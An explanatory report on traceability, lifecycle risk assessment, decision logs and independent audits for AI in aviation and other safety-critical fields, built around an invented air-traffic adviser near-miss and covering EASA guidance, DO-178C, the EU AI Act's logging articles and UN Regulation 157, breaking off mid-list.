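# Risk assessment, decision logs and independent audits for AI in aviation and other safety-critical fields

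## Why decisions made with AI are hard to trace, and what is proposed

In safety-critical fields such as aviation, road transport, medicine and power generation, an error can kill people. AI systems now advise or act in several of these fields, which creates a problem of accountability. When something goes wrong, someone has to find out why a decision was made and who is responsible for it. Engineers and regulators have proposed three tools for this: repeated risk assessment throughout the system's life, logs of its decisions, and independent audits. Aviation is the obvious place to study them because it has used versions of all three for decades, mostly on machines without AI.

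An AI-mediated decision is one that an AI system makes, or that a person makes based on its output. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct how such a decision was made, which inputs and system version it was based on, and who was responsible for it.

### An invented incident

Suppose an air traffic controller is handling busy high-altitude airspace, with thunderstorms to the west. The controller uses an AI adviser, a program trained on years of recorded traffic, and its maker installed a new version of the model nine days ago. The adviser suggests turning a northbound airliner 20 degrees to the right, away from the weather. The controller has eleven other aircraft to watch and the suggestion looks sensible, so the controller radios the turn to the crew. Four minutes later, the airliner passes 2.5 nautical miles from a cargo plane at the same height, in airspace where the rules require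 five. No one is injured.

Real systems are moving in this direction. In September 2026 the FAA, which regulates US aviation and runs the country's air traffic control, launched SMART, a tool that combines roughly 200 data streams to help traffic managers anticipate congestion and bad weather (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*). *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) describes an $875 million push for efficiency and critics who think it leaves bigger problems in air traffic control unsolved. By November the FAA had taken its AI system nationwide (Broderick, 2026, *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide*). Controllers keep the final decision, according to WFTV's *New AI system launched to assist air traffic controllers with flight routes* (2026). Forecasting congestion is less direct than steering a particular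 airliner, but as in the invented case, the program suggests and a person decides.

An investigator would want to know at least this much:

- What did the adviser receive? That means radar tracks, flight plans and weather as they stood at that second, including anything late or missing. Was the freighter in the data at all?
- Which version of the model was running, what data had its makers trained it on, and what did they change nine days earlier?
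- What exactly did the screen show: a bare heading, or a heading with alternatives and some sign of doubt?
- Did that afternoon's traffic and weather lie within the conditions for which the makers had built and tested the model?
- How long did the controller look at the suggestion, and what grounds did the controller have for refusing it?
- Had anyone foreseen this kind of failure, and who judged the remaining risk acceptable?
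- Who answers for the outcome: the controller, the controller's employer, the maker, or the authority that approved the adviser?

A decision log is a time-stamped record of a decision's inputs and outputs, the system version and the human responses. It would settle many of the factual questions. The question about conditions concerns the adviser's operational design domain, the stated conditions within which an AI component should work. Operating data can also drift, which means that they change until they differ greatly from the conditions in which the model was trained and tested. A summer of unusual storms could cause drift even if the software stays the same.

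Other questions concern what happened before that afternoon. Lifecycle risk assessment means identifying hazards and judging their risk before use, after each change, and during operation until retirement, so the new version should have prompted a new assessment. The results would go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The controller's employer would have a safety management system, its standing procedures for finding, controlling and reviewing safety risks. The airline would have flight data monitoring, the routine analysis of data from ordinary flights to find unsafe trends, which might have revealed earlier odd turns.

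An independent audit is an examination against stated criteria by people who do not answer to those they examine. Some checks are less independent. Under delegated certification, a regulator lets a manufacturer's own staff make some of the compliance findings. Either an outside body or the manufacturer itself can carry out a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows whether a product meets legal requirements.

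### Who decides, by EASA's levels

Responsibility for a decision depends on how much the people in charge had handed over to the AI. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, divides AI systems into levels on this basis, though its detailed rules on AI are still proposals. EASA (2026) also lists a Level 0, for automation with no link to any decision. The right-hand column below applies the scheme to the invented adviser.

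| Level | Division of work | What the adviser would do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Clean up radar data in the background |
| 1A, augmentation | The system supports a person's grasp of the situation | Highlight two converging aircraft |
| 1B, assistance | The system supports the choice of action; the person decides and acts | Suggest the turn, which the controller radios |
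| 2A, cooperation | The system can act within a fixed division of tasks; the person oversees and can override | Send the turn to the cockpit while the controller watches |
| 2B, collaboration | As 2A, but person and system redivide the tasks as they go | Take over part of the traffic as the storm moves |
| 3A, advanced automation | The system decides and acts; a person monitors remotely | Run the sector with a remote supervisor |
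| 3B, advanced automation | The system decides and acts with no supervision | Run the sector alone |

The hypothetical adviser belongs at Level 1B. EASA holds that accountability stays with the person at Levels 1 and 2, as it does today, and needs rethinking only at Level 3. Under that position, the controller who accepted the turn is accountable for it, despite having had only a few seconds to decide and no view of the reasons behind the suggestion. EASA also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and advises authorities to ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions.

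### How ordinary software stays traceable

Suppose the same screen also has a conventional conflict alarm. One requirement is that the alarm must sound whenever two aircraft will pass within five miles of each other in the next two minutes. Engineers break this into more detailed requirements. A programmer writes a line of code that compares the predicted distance with five miles, and a tester checks it at 4.9 and 5.1 miles. If the alarm later fails to sound when it should, an investigator can trace the failure to the line of code, then to the requirement, and then to the people who wrote and reviewed both.

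For airborne software, the standard DO-178C makes this chain compulsory (DO-278 is its counterpart for ground systems). *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes how the chain works where a failure could be catastrophic. Every system requirement must lead through software requirements to source code and test cases, and every piece of code must lead back to a requirement. Code with no requirement counts as a defect in certification even if it works perfectly, because nobody can say what it is for.

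### Where a trained model breaks the chain

The adviser's makers choose a neural network's general form and give it examples, and a training algorithm then adjusts its many numerical weights until the outputs fit the examples well enough. These weights, rather than a rule someone wrote, determine which heading the adviser chooses. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, call it practically impossible to map the weights to particular functions. An investigator can read the source code but will find only instructions to multiply and add.

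The difficulty in tracing decisions starts with the requirement. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a camera system that has to detect runways. No engineer can describe everything a runway might look like in every light and weather, so developers collect millions of images in the hope that these will cover what the written requirement leaves out. The images become part of the specification, so if they miss a case, the requirement misses it too, and no reader of the documents will notice.

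Testing is also less informative for a neural network than for an ordinary program. An ordinary program has branches (if the distance is below five, do this, otherwise do that), and testers measure how many of them their tests exercise. Code that no test reaches is suspicious. A network has hardly any branches, and every input passes through the same arithmetic. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a case in which one randomly picked input exercised 100% of a network's code. The first test of the adviser could therefore exercise all of its code without checking how it handles a freighter crossing behind a storm.

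Specialists do not dispute this. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018) were already looking for substitutes for the missing traceability links in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the industry committee drafting a standard for machine learning in aviation, treats the break in traceability as generally accepted.

Sources agree less on what exactly has gone wrong. Zietsman emphasizes randomness, since some AI systems, including many language models, sample their outputs and can answer the same question differently twice. But Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that the outputs of the networks now under discussion for aircraft are "neither random nor unpredictable". Their logic is hard to trace because it comes from correlations in data and not from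 requirements that a person wrote. Repeatable outputs matter a lot to an investigator. If the adviser's weights were frozen and someone kept the inputs, the model version and the details of the computer it ran on, an engineer should be able to rerun the model and get the same 20-degree turn. The investigator could then move the freighter or remove the storm in the inputs and see whether the suggestion changes. Neither test is possible if the inputs or the old version are missing.

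To replace the broken chain, regulators propose a record of where the model came from. This is part of what EASA calls learning assurance, the planned activities that show a trained model and its data are fit for the intended function. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) summarises early recommendations that EASA and the company Daedalean drew from work on a runway detector. The recommendations are to trace data to their origins, use a training process that others can repeat, and check the finished model separately. The record would show which data and training run produced the version installed nine days before the incident, but not why that version favoured a right turn.

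For low-stakes uses, engineers can avoid the problem. DO-178C grades software from A (a failure could be catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety), and Dmitriev and colleagues show that level D does not require the links that a neural network lacks. Collins Aerospace took this approach in the United States with a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the company deliberately chose a level D function and that the FAA agreed on a way to show compliance. This is a sensible way to begin, but it does not supply the missing links, and a system that recommends headings in crowded airspace would presumably face stricter requirements.

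### The 2021 proposal

If nobody can read the reasons for a decision off the model, the alternative is to gather other evidence about it. *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, published in 2021 by Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, is the fullest early statement of that idea. Its twenty authors included two NASA engineers, an employee of the reinsurer Swiss Re, and Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the United States. The paper argues that the many published sets of AI principles (it cites a survey of 84) give little practical help to anyone building or running a system. It proposes three principles of its own, called "AAA", and independent auditors to check that they are followed.

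Before a system is used, developers carry out an *assessment* in which they list what could go wrong, rank each risk by probability and severity, and document what they did about it. For systems that keep learning, the assessment continues during use to catch assumptions that no longer hold. An *audit trail* records what the system did and in what context, so that analysts can examine failures and assign responsibility. *Adherence* means complying with local and sector rules. A care robot, for example, may have to satisfy both a city's privacy law and the health regulator. The authors expected pressure to come from insurers, courts and government agencies. An insurer, for instance, needs to know who caused a loss, which gets complicated when a garage repairs a self-driving car's flat tyre and disturbs its sensors, and the car later crashes.

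The proposal borrows from two older institutions, one of which is financial auditing. Falco and colleagues note that when common accounting principles were introduced in the United States in 1973, the securities regulator made listed companies adopt them in less than 18 months, and that investors now generally trust audited accounts. They want the same for AI, with rules that an auditor can mark as met or not met. The auditor would see information that the company keeps from the public, which would protect trade secrets. The analogy is weaker than it looks because an auditor can answer yes or no to whether an AI adviser keeps a log, but not to whether it is safe in thunderstorms. Falco and colleagues concede that the technical specifications for such systems had yet to be developed. They also mention failures of the financial model, including Enron and the subprime mortgage crisis, and the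 risk that auditors will falsify their findings for money.

The other model for an audit trail is the flight recorder, which Falco and colleagues credit with a pivotal part in making aviation safe. They add that people must still investigate accidents, using witnesses and physical evidence alongside the recorded data. Robotics at the time had neither a standard recorder nor established procedures for such investigations. Falco and colleagues also equate the audit trail with "traceability" in the engineers' sense, the chain from requirement to code, but the two are different. A log of the controller's afternoon would preserve the adviser's inputs and outputs and allow a replay, but it could not restore the link between requirement and behaviour that training removed.

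The invented adviser falls outside their proposal, which covers systems that act automatically on their own decisions. Their argument still applies, though, because a person who accepts a suggestion in two seconds leaves an investigator with much the same questions.

Parts of the proposal had been suggested before. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of them at Google, set out a procedure for a company's own staff to audit AI systems before launch. They argued that insiders can examine the training data and the intermediate versions of a model, while outside auditors often see only its outputs. The drawback is that internal auditors work for the company they are auditing. The same year, another group of researchers recommended audit trails and third-party auditing as ways to check what AI developers claim about their systems.

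### Four meanings of "it works"

Falco and colleagues presented a design without a trial and wrote that it would need testing on working systems. Such a test could address four different questions.

The easiest thing to establish is whether people carry the tool out, such as whether the maker reassessed the new version, the log was running or an auditor came. Next is whether the tool finds faults, since even a long assessment can miss a hazard such as crossing traffic near storms. The third is whether it changes behaviour. After an auditor's report, the employer could withdraw the new version or redesign the screen, or it could file the report and carry on as before. The last is whether the tool reduces harm, so that fewer aircraft come too close and fewer people die.

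Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the next. Even a complete log won't help anyone find problems unless someone reads it. Harm can also fall for unrelated reasons, such as better radar or lighter traffic, so a drop in accidents after audits begin is weak evidence that the audits caused it.

Reducing harm is the main aim, but it is very hard to measure in aviation. Raji and colleagues give a rate of one commercial airline accident per two million flights. At that rate, an organisation handling 500,000 flights a year would expect one accident every four years. If a new audit regime halved the risk, the expected count over twenty years would fall from five to two and a half, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide. Researchers can get answers about the other three much sooner, which makes it tempting to use those answers in place of evidence about harm.

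## What risk assessment over a system's life requires

Aviation authorities required safety assessments long before anyone proposed using neural networks in control rooms. EASA applies the same principles to AI and adds guidance on the problems that training creates. Its most detailed guidance is the Concept Paper on machine learning, whose 283-page Issue 02 appeared in March 2024. The paper isn't binding, but it describes what EASA expects to ask companies for. EASA has tried parts of it on use cases such as a runway detector and an automatic taxiing system developed with Boeing. These trials suggest that engineers can follow the steps, but they provide little evidence about whether the steps find faults.

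### Intended function and operating conditions

A risk assessment starts by describing the system's job. EASA suggests that authorities ask which task the system supports, which decisions it may influence, what its operating limits are and what it should not be used for. The maker of the hypothetical air traffic adviser might answer that it suggests headings in high-altitude airspace, never suggests changes of height, and is unfit for use when radar data are more than five seconds old.

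Engineers then separate the AI part from everything around it. EASA calls this part the AI/ML constituent, which consists of the trained model and the ordinary software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. The constituent's operational design domain can differ from the operational domain of the whole system. For example, the system's domain might include a radar outage because the controller has to keep working through one. If the constituent's domain excludes radar outages, the surrounding software has to detect the outage and hide the suggestion.

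These declared limits partly replace the lost link between requirement and code. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of EASA's latest draft, the agency calls the two domains a "proxy" for traceability. An investigator who can't find out why the model chose a right turn can at least determine whether it was working within its limits. But conditions such as twelve aircraft, storms to the west and fresh radar data can each be within range even though the combination never occurred in the training data.

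### Hazards, severity and allowed failure rates

For each function, engineers ask what would happen if it stopped, came late or gave a wrong result. If a system that advises air traffic controllers stops displaying advice, the controller notices and works without it. A plausible but wrong heading is more dangerous because nothing on the screen shows that it is wrong. AI also adds new hazards. Examples in *Innovative approaches to approval and certification* (Contissa, Galli and colleagues, 2024) include corrupted training data, events outside the system's programming, and people who rely on automation so heavily that they overlook warnings.

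Each hazard gets a severity class, which determines how rare it has to be. The table gives the usual scale for large aeroplanes, with the limits that EASA set in Issue 02 for the first AI applications it would accept. Supervised learning uses training examples labelled with the correct answers, while unsupervised learning uses unlabelled examples.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average rate per flight hour | Software level | Trained models EASA would first accept |
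|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A | None |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | None |
| Major | Much heavier workload, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | Supervised only |
| Minor | Slightly reduced safety margin | 1 in 1,000 | D | Supervised or unsupervised |

Air traffic systems have separate software assurance levels, and EASA also excludes the two most critical of those. It cites limited operational experience and the current lack of accepted ways to meet some of the hardest objectives.

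The rates apply to failures of the whole system. Engineers normally develop a program with the rigour of level A and treat that as sufficient, without claiming that it fails only once in a billion hours. A neural network is harder to fit into this scheme because developers can measure its error rate, which is often far too high. A model that makes one suggestion an hour and errs once in 10,000 suggestions is ten times over the limit for a major failure, if each error could cause one. A conventional program or a person therefore has to catch most of the errors. The rates at the top of the table are also too low for any practical amount of testing to demonstrate directly.

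### Data, training and verification

Under learning assurance, developers must find and correct errors in the learning process. The model must also generalise, meaning it performs well on data it has never seen, and be robust, meaning it still performs well despite small disturbances or unusual inputs.

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W. Developers use the operational design domain to decide what data they need, then collect and label the data and divide them into sets. They train the model on one set, tune it on another and set a third aside for the final test. This separation is easy to spoil. If recordings from the same stormy afternoon end up in both the training and test sets, the adviser will look better than it is, because some of the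 test data will closely match the data it was trained on.

In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, Agogino, Brat and colleagues at NASA (2024) list the evidence a regulator might want from each stage. They ask for proof of performance during development, for the finished model, and again after engineers have turned it into the program that will run in service. The last check is needed because the conversion can alter the network, for example by rounding its weights to save memory. The recommendations cover only models that stay fixed after supervised training, and they leave open how much evidence is enough for a given level of criticality. Two companies could therefore both follow every step, and an authority would still lack an agreed basis for accepting one test set and rejecting the other as too small.

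EASA also expects the evidence to be insufficient in some areas, and asks developers to reduce the remaining risk by other means. For the adviser, this could be a conventional program that predicts the positions of all nearby aircraft and blocks any suggested heading that would bring two of them within five miles of each other. Such a program could have blocked the 20-degree turn if its data had included the freighter. Engineers could also trace every line of the program to a requirement.

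### Why an assessment before use goes out of date

Suppose, using invented figures, that the adviser makes a million suggestions a year and one in 10,000 is wrong, or 100 a year. If controllers miss one in 50 of these, two errors get through, and the authority accepts that risk. Over the next two years, traffic patterns drift and the error rate triples. Meanwhile the controllers, who have seen thousands of good suggestions, check them less carefully and now miss one wrong suggestion in ten.

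| Situation | Wrong suggestions a year | Caught by controllers | Uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|
| As assessed before use | 100 | 98 | 2 |
| Drift only | 300 | 294 | 6 |
| Heavier reliance only | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Both | 300 | 270 | 30 |

The risk has risen fifteenfold without any change to the software. The original assessment may have been correct when its authors signed it, but both of its main assumptions are now false.

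Monitoring in service is supposed to catch this. EASA's proposed rules, as the agency describes them in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, would require organisations to define measurable indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records that accident investigators could also use. How well monitoring works depends heavily on the choice of indicator. An obvious one for the adviser is the number of wrong suggestions that controllers reject. It would reveal the drift, since rejections would rise from 98 to 294. But if only reliance changed, rejections would fall from 98 to 90 while uncaught errors rose from two to ten, and a manager could easily mistake the fall in rejections for an improvement.

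Spot checks wouldn't help much either. Even in the worst row, a random sample of 10,000 suggestions would contain an average of 0.3 uncaught errors. The employer would do better to have a program compare every accepted suggestion with what the aircraft did afterwards and flag each case where two aircraft came too close.

### Reassessment after a change

EASA's proposal doesn't permit AI systems in certified environments to keep learning while in use. Developers have to train a new version offline and introduce it through a controlled, documented change. Agogino and colleagues describe this as a new fixed model replacing the old one.

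The version installed nine days before the invented incident was a different model. Retraining can alter every weight, so good results for the old version don't establish that the new one is safe, even if the new one scores better on average. A sensible reassessment would include running both versions on the same recorded traffic and examining the cases where they disagree, especially those where the old version was right. It would also include checking how controllers use the new version, since they may have learned to distrust the old one in situations the new one handles well, or to trust it in situations the new one handles badly. A new route through the sector or a shortage of staff can undermine the assessment just as badly, even when the software hasn't changed.

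Requiring full approval for every update can leave a known fault in service during the review. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore lets makers of medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan. Its guidance on these plans for AI, finalised in December 2024, asks the maker to describe the changes it intends, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application for each. For example, the maker of a program that detects strokes on brain scans could retrain it for a new type of scanner, provided it still found an agreed share of strokes in a specified test. A change outside the plan would generally need a new review if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Because the FDA approves the tests before the changes are made, a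 hazard the tests don't cover could go undetected in every update under the plan.

### What the June 2026 draft adds

EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper in June and took comments until August 12. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and to symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit facts and rules. It also covers Level 3 (advanced automation). mefby reports that the draft cautiously begins to allow ready-made systems such as large language models, under strict limits on criticality.

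For Level 3, the draft describes two forms of oversight. In remote oversight, a person intervenes when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, which is unrelated to delegated certification, a separate technical system takes over the monitoring. Remote oversight depends on the AI system recognising its own problems, which it may fail to do when conditions fall outside its design domain.

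The draft would also let an EASA board lower an AI system's required assurance level by one step if the system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures and never below a fixed floor. Issue 02 did not allow any reduction in assurance level inside AI constituents. The change has some logic, because refusing a system that would prevent accidents also leads to deaths. But the expected benefit is a forecast, and drift or heavier reliance on the system could eliminate it after the board has lowered the level.

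Another new element is "shadow operations", in which a system runs on live data to build up service experience. If the adviser ran this way for a summer with its suggestions hidden from controllers, its makers could count how often it was wrong in real storms, but they would learn nothing about whether controllers would come to rely on them.

### How European law reaches the adviser

The European Union's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but its requirements for high-risk systems don't bind the adviser's maker directly. The Act exempts high-risk AI from nearly all of these requirements when it is part of a product whose sector has its own approval system. Since *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, only Article 6(1) on classification, Article 60a on real-world testing and Articles 102 to 112 apply to these products. Articles 57 to 59, on supervised trials, also apply,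 but only to the extent that the sector's own law has incorporated the high-risk requirements. The relevant list, Section B of Annex I, includes the main aviation regulation only for uncrewed aircraft. Article 108 is the relevant provision for the rest of civil aviation.

Article 108 amends the aviation regulation. When the European Commission adopts aviation rules on AI systems that are safety components, the requirements for high-risk AI "shall be taken into account", in the wording reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)*. This duty on the Commission is weaker than an instruction to copy the requirements. The 2026 amendment added the same duty to seven more articles of the aviation regulation, including those on air operations and aerodromes. It also redefined "safety component", so the adviser would qualify if its failure endangered people, even if its maker described it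 as a tool for efficiency.

One of the requirements to take into account is Article 9, on risk management. The text in the European Commission's *Article 9* describes a continuous process that runs through the system's whole life. The provider has to:

- identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights in the intended use;
- estimate the risks in that use and under foreseeable misuse;
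- evaluate further risks that emerge from data gathered after the system goes on the market;
- adopt measures against the risks, by design where technically feasible, and judge whether what remains is acceptable.

Article 9 requires providers to test a system before release, against measures and probability thresholds they set in advance. Most of its requirements would be familiar to an aviation company. It gives no figure for an acceptable risk, and providers may combine the required work with risk procedures they already follow under other EU law.

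Articles 102 to 110 of the AI Act, including Article 108, have applied since July 27, 2026. The Act's high-risk requirements apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. The 2028 date is a deadline for medical devices but not for aircraft and air traffic systems, whose obligations will come from aviation rules with their own dates. The high-risk requirements were delayed partly because technical standards were missing. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the standards for high-risk systems.

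On November 10, 2025, EASA published draft aviation rules for public comment in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA describes the draft as a set of detailed specifications in response to the Act's high-risk requirements. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it covers systems that assist or cooperate with people, that comments closed in March, and that EASA still had to respond to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (AIN, 2025) gave 2026 as the planned year for that proposal, but Ryan still described it as a future step in September.

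In the meantime, EASA says it applies its concept papers to individual certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a design that existing rules don't cover. One project is an AI system for detecting other aircraft. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, thought the system could be certified early in 2026, with continuous safety assessment once it was in service.

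### The American roadmap and the shared standard

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, is a plan for developing methods to assure the safety of AI, which the industry lacks according to the roadmap. It contains no new requirements. The FAA wants to use existing aviation rules wherever they are adequate, begin with low-risk applications and adjust its methods as it gains experience. It also wants different assurance methods for "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, and "learning" AI, which adapts in operation.

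The FAA and EASA differ in emphasis on who is responsible. EASA speaks of "human-AI teaming" and leaves accountability with the human user at Levels 1 and 2. The FAA rejects such language, saying that AI cannot be a copilot and that responsibility moves from the operator to the system's designer when automation takes over a task. After the invented incident, an investigator following the FAA's reasoning would look beyond the controller's actions and ask whether the adviser met its requirements and whether its maker had been realistic about what it left to the controller.

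The use of AI in aviation has advanced in some areas since the roadmap was published. The Collins Aerospace altitude adviser fits the roadmap's approach of starting with low-risk uses. The FAA's own traffic tool, SMART, is largely outside the roadmap's scope because the roadmap covers aircraft and related systems for use in flight. The roadmap also cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, but the roadmap's aviation principles rest on the FAA's existing powers.

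EASA and the FAA are counting on industry to supply much of the missing detail, and much of that should come from ARP6983/ED-324, the joint SAE International and EUROCAE standard for machine learning. EASA said in 2024 that it would use this work to help complete its list of acceptable methods, and the FAA also wants to adopt industry standards where appropriate. The standard was still a draft in the committee's 2025 presentation. Until regulators recognise a finished standard, each applicant has to negotiate its own way of showing compliance.

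### What "the same standards" means

American manufacturers and European pilots both ask for AI to meet the same standards as other aviation systems, but they want different things. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* opposes stricter safety requirements for AI than for a conventional system with the same risk. It argues that AI is just one way to provide a function, so regulators should judge the safety of the whole system instead of regulating the model, and write new rules only where they find a real gap. The association considers current certification largely suitable for models that stay fixed after training. It also warns that separate national rules could prevent a manufacturer from designing a product in one country and selling it everywhere.

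In Halldale's article, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, says AI should meet the same certification standards as any other system. It takes this to mean that people must be able to understand and track how the system produces its outputs, so it considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical use. It argues that investigators need access to the reasoning after a failure, and that a system at the edge of its design domain may stop responding or invent a solution without alerting the crew. The association also wants humans to remain the sole decision-makers. It opposes giving AI even limited operational authority with current technology, a position that would exclude Level 2.

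The manufacturers have the better argument about the risk target, since passengers gain nothing from a rule that accepts a given risk from ordinary software and rejects the same risk from a neural network. But the evidence used for ordinary software isn't sufficient for a trained network, which lacks the link from code to requirement. The pilots are right to insist on this, but their remedy doesn't stop every error. The hypothetical adviser leaves every decision to a human, and thirty errors a year still get through in the worst row of the table.

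## What a decision log must contain

When an error goes uncaught, investigators depend on the decision log. EASA covers the log's contents in objective EXP-09 of its Concept Paper, Issue 02. A company seeking approval must provide the means to record and retrieve the data needed to explain afterwards how the AI system behaved and interacted with its user.

### Three uses for recorded data

The organisation that uses the AI system needs the logged data for its safety management system, to check that people use the AI safely and that the organisation's precautions work. An airline, for example, could add the data to its flight data monitoring. The system's designer needs data from everyday operation to check whether the system behaves as expected and to notice drift. Official investigators need data after an accident or serious incident.

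Records for the user organisation and the designer must contain enough to detect deviations from expected behaviour. They should show what each deviation was, when it happened, how severe it was, and the order of inputs and outputs during it and, as far as possible, before it. They should also allow a reader to follow trends over longer periods. This requires a definition of what counts as a deviation. The 20-degree turn looked like a normal suggestion, so a recorder that saved details only after an alarm would have saved nothing about it.

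EASA's start and stop rule reduces that risk by requiring recording to begin automatically, no later than when the AI system starts, and to continue for as long as the system operates. Nobody has to remember to switch recording on, and investigators can compare an incident with normal operation.

Investigators must be able to reconstruct how the system operated and interacted with its user before the event, including any breakdown in their cooperation. EASA notes that this may require recordings of voice communications or images of the user's actions at the workstation. EASA is referring only to official safety investigations, which aim to prevent further accidents and do not establish individual responsibility. Traceability also covers who was responsible for each decision, so a log could satisfy EXP-09 and still not show a court who approved the new version.

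Only accident investigation requires crash-protected memory, and only if the AI system is on board an aircraft. An airline looking for trends can copy the data after landing, and if an aircraft is destroyed, the airline loses data from one flight out of thousands. An investigator needs the data from that flight, so EASA also asks for memory that keeps data for a long time without power, ways to locate it after a crash, and tools for reading it when damaged. The air traffic adviser runs on the ground, so it needs reliable storage but not crash protection.

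For everyday monitoring, retrieval means timely access to all the data, along with the tools and documents needed to put it in a form people can analyse. One recording system may serve all three uses. EASA says it is often better to send the data to a dedicated recorder than to have the AI system keep its own log. Otherwise, a fault in the AI system could damage the evidence of that fault.

Under related objectives, the AI system should give a level of confidence in its output. It should also check whether the range and distribution of its inputs lie within the operational design domain, whether its outputs stay within the expected performance, and whether its confidence is high enough. The log should include the confidence level and the results of these checks.

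EXP-09 and its detailed provisions don't mention the model version. An airline's or control centre's configuration records should contain it, but it is safer to put it in every log entry as well, so that investigators don't have to match two sets of records by date.

EASA's announcement of Proposed Issue 03 mentions no change to recording. In unsupervised Level 3 operations, no witness could supply information missing from the log.

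### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act divides duties between the provider, who develops a high-risk system or puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it. The European Union's *Article 12 Record-keeping* (2024) requires these systems to have built-in logging. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the provider's duty to keep the logs. In the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties and Article 73 contains the rules on incidents.

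| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its life |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system in use, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents and investigate them, without first altering the system in ways that could hide the cause |

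The European Union's *Article 12, EU AI Act* (2024) requires logs to cover events relevant to three purposes: identifying when the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. These are the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Makers of other systems must decide for themselves what to record. Article 12 requires a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, but the Act doesn't define traceability, so one maker could log every radar track and another only the final heading, and both could call their logs appropriate.

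Six months is also too short for some purposes. In the earlier example, the adviser's error rate tripled over two years, and an employer with only the last six months of logs couldn't compare it with the rate at the start. None of the four articles expressly requires the provider to keep the older versions of the model needed for a replay.

Under Article 73, a provider must inform the authorities before its investigation changes the AI system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The provider only has to give notice, and the rule doesn't expressly mention logs. It applies only to serious incidents, which the Act defines by their results, such as death, serious harm to health or serious damage to property. The invented near miss wouldn't qualify because it injured no one and damaged nothing. Aviation law defines a "serious incident" as one in which an accident was highly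 probable, so a near collision can count.

Most of these duties don't reach civil aviation through the AI Act. The requirements that the Commission must take into account for aviation include Article 12 but not Articles 19, 26 or 73. For machinery, the Commission must carry over the same requirements and several other articles, including 19 and 73 (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). In aviation, Regulation (EU) 996/2010 separately obliges everyone involved in an accident or serious incident to preserve documents and recordings. For the adviser's logs, this rule is stronger than Article 73.

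Technical standards should eventually supply the missing detail. The European prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and the international ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging by AI systems, but both were still drafts in 2025. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) points out that people affected by certain AI decisions have had a right to an explanation since August 2026, but the postponement of the high-risk requirements means that the logs that could support one become compulsory over a year later.

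*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) examined more than 25 existing log formats and found none that combined the model's output, the rules applied to it, its links to other systems, and the information needed for oversight, such as human overrides. The paper proposes a format that does, with six groups of fields: the context of the decision, the logic applied, the other systems involved, indicators of quality, any human override, and the time. The format grew out of work on systems such as fraud detection, and Solozobov assessed its feasibility from published measurements of other logging systems, so it has not yet been shown to work in a control room.

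### The compulsory log in automated cars

Road vehicles already have a detailed logging rule. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that steer a car within its lane and control its speed while the driver attends to something else. It requires a data storage system for automated driving, which makes an entry when:

- the driver activates the system, or the system switches off, for example because the driver took the wheel;
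- the system asks the driver to take over;
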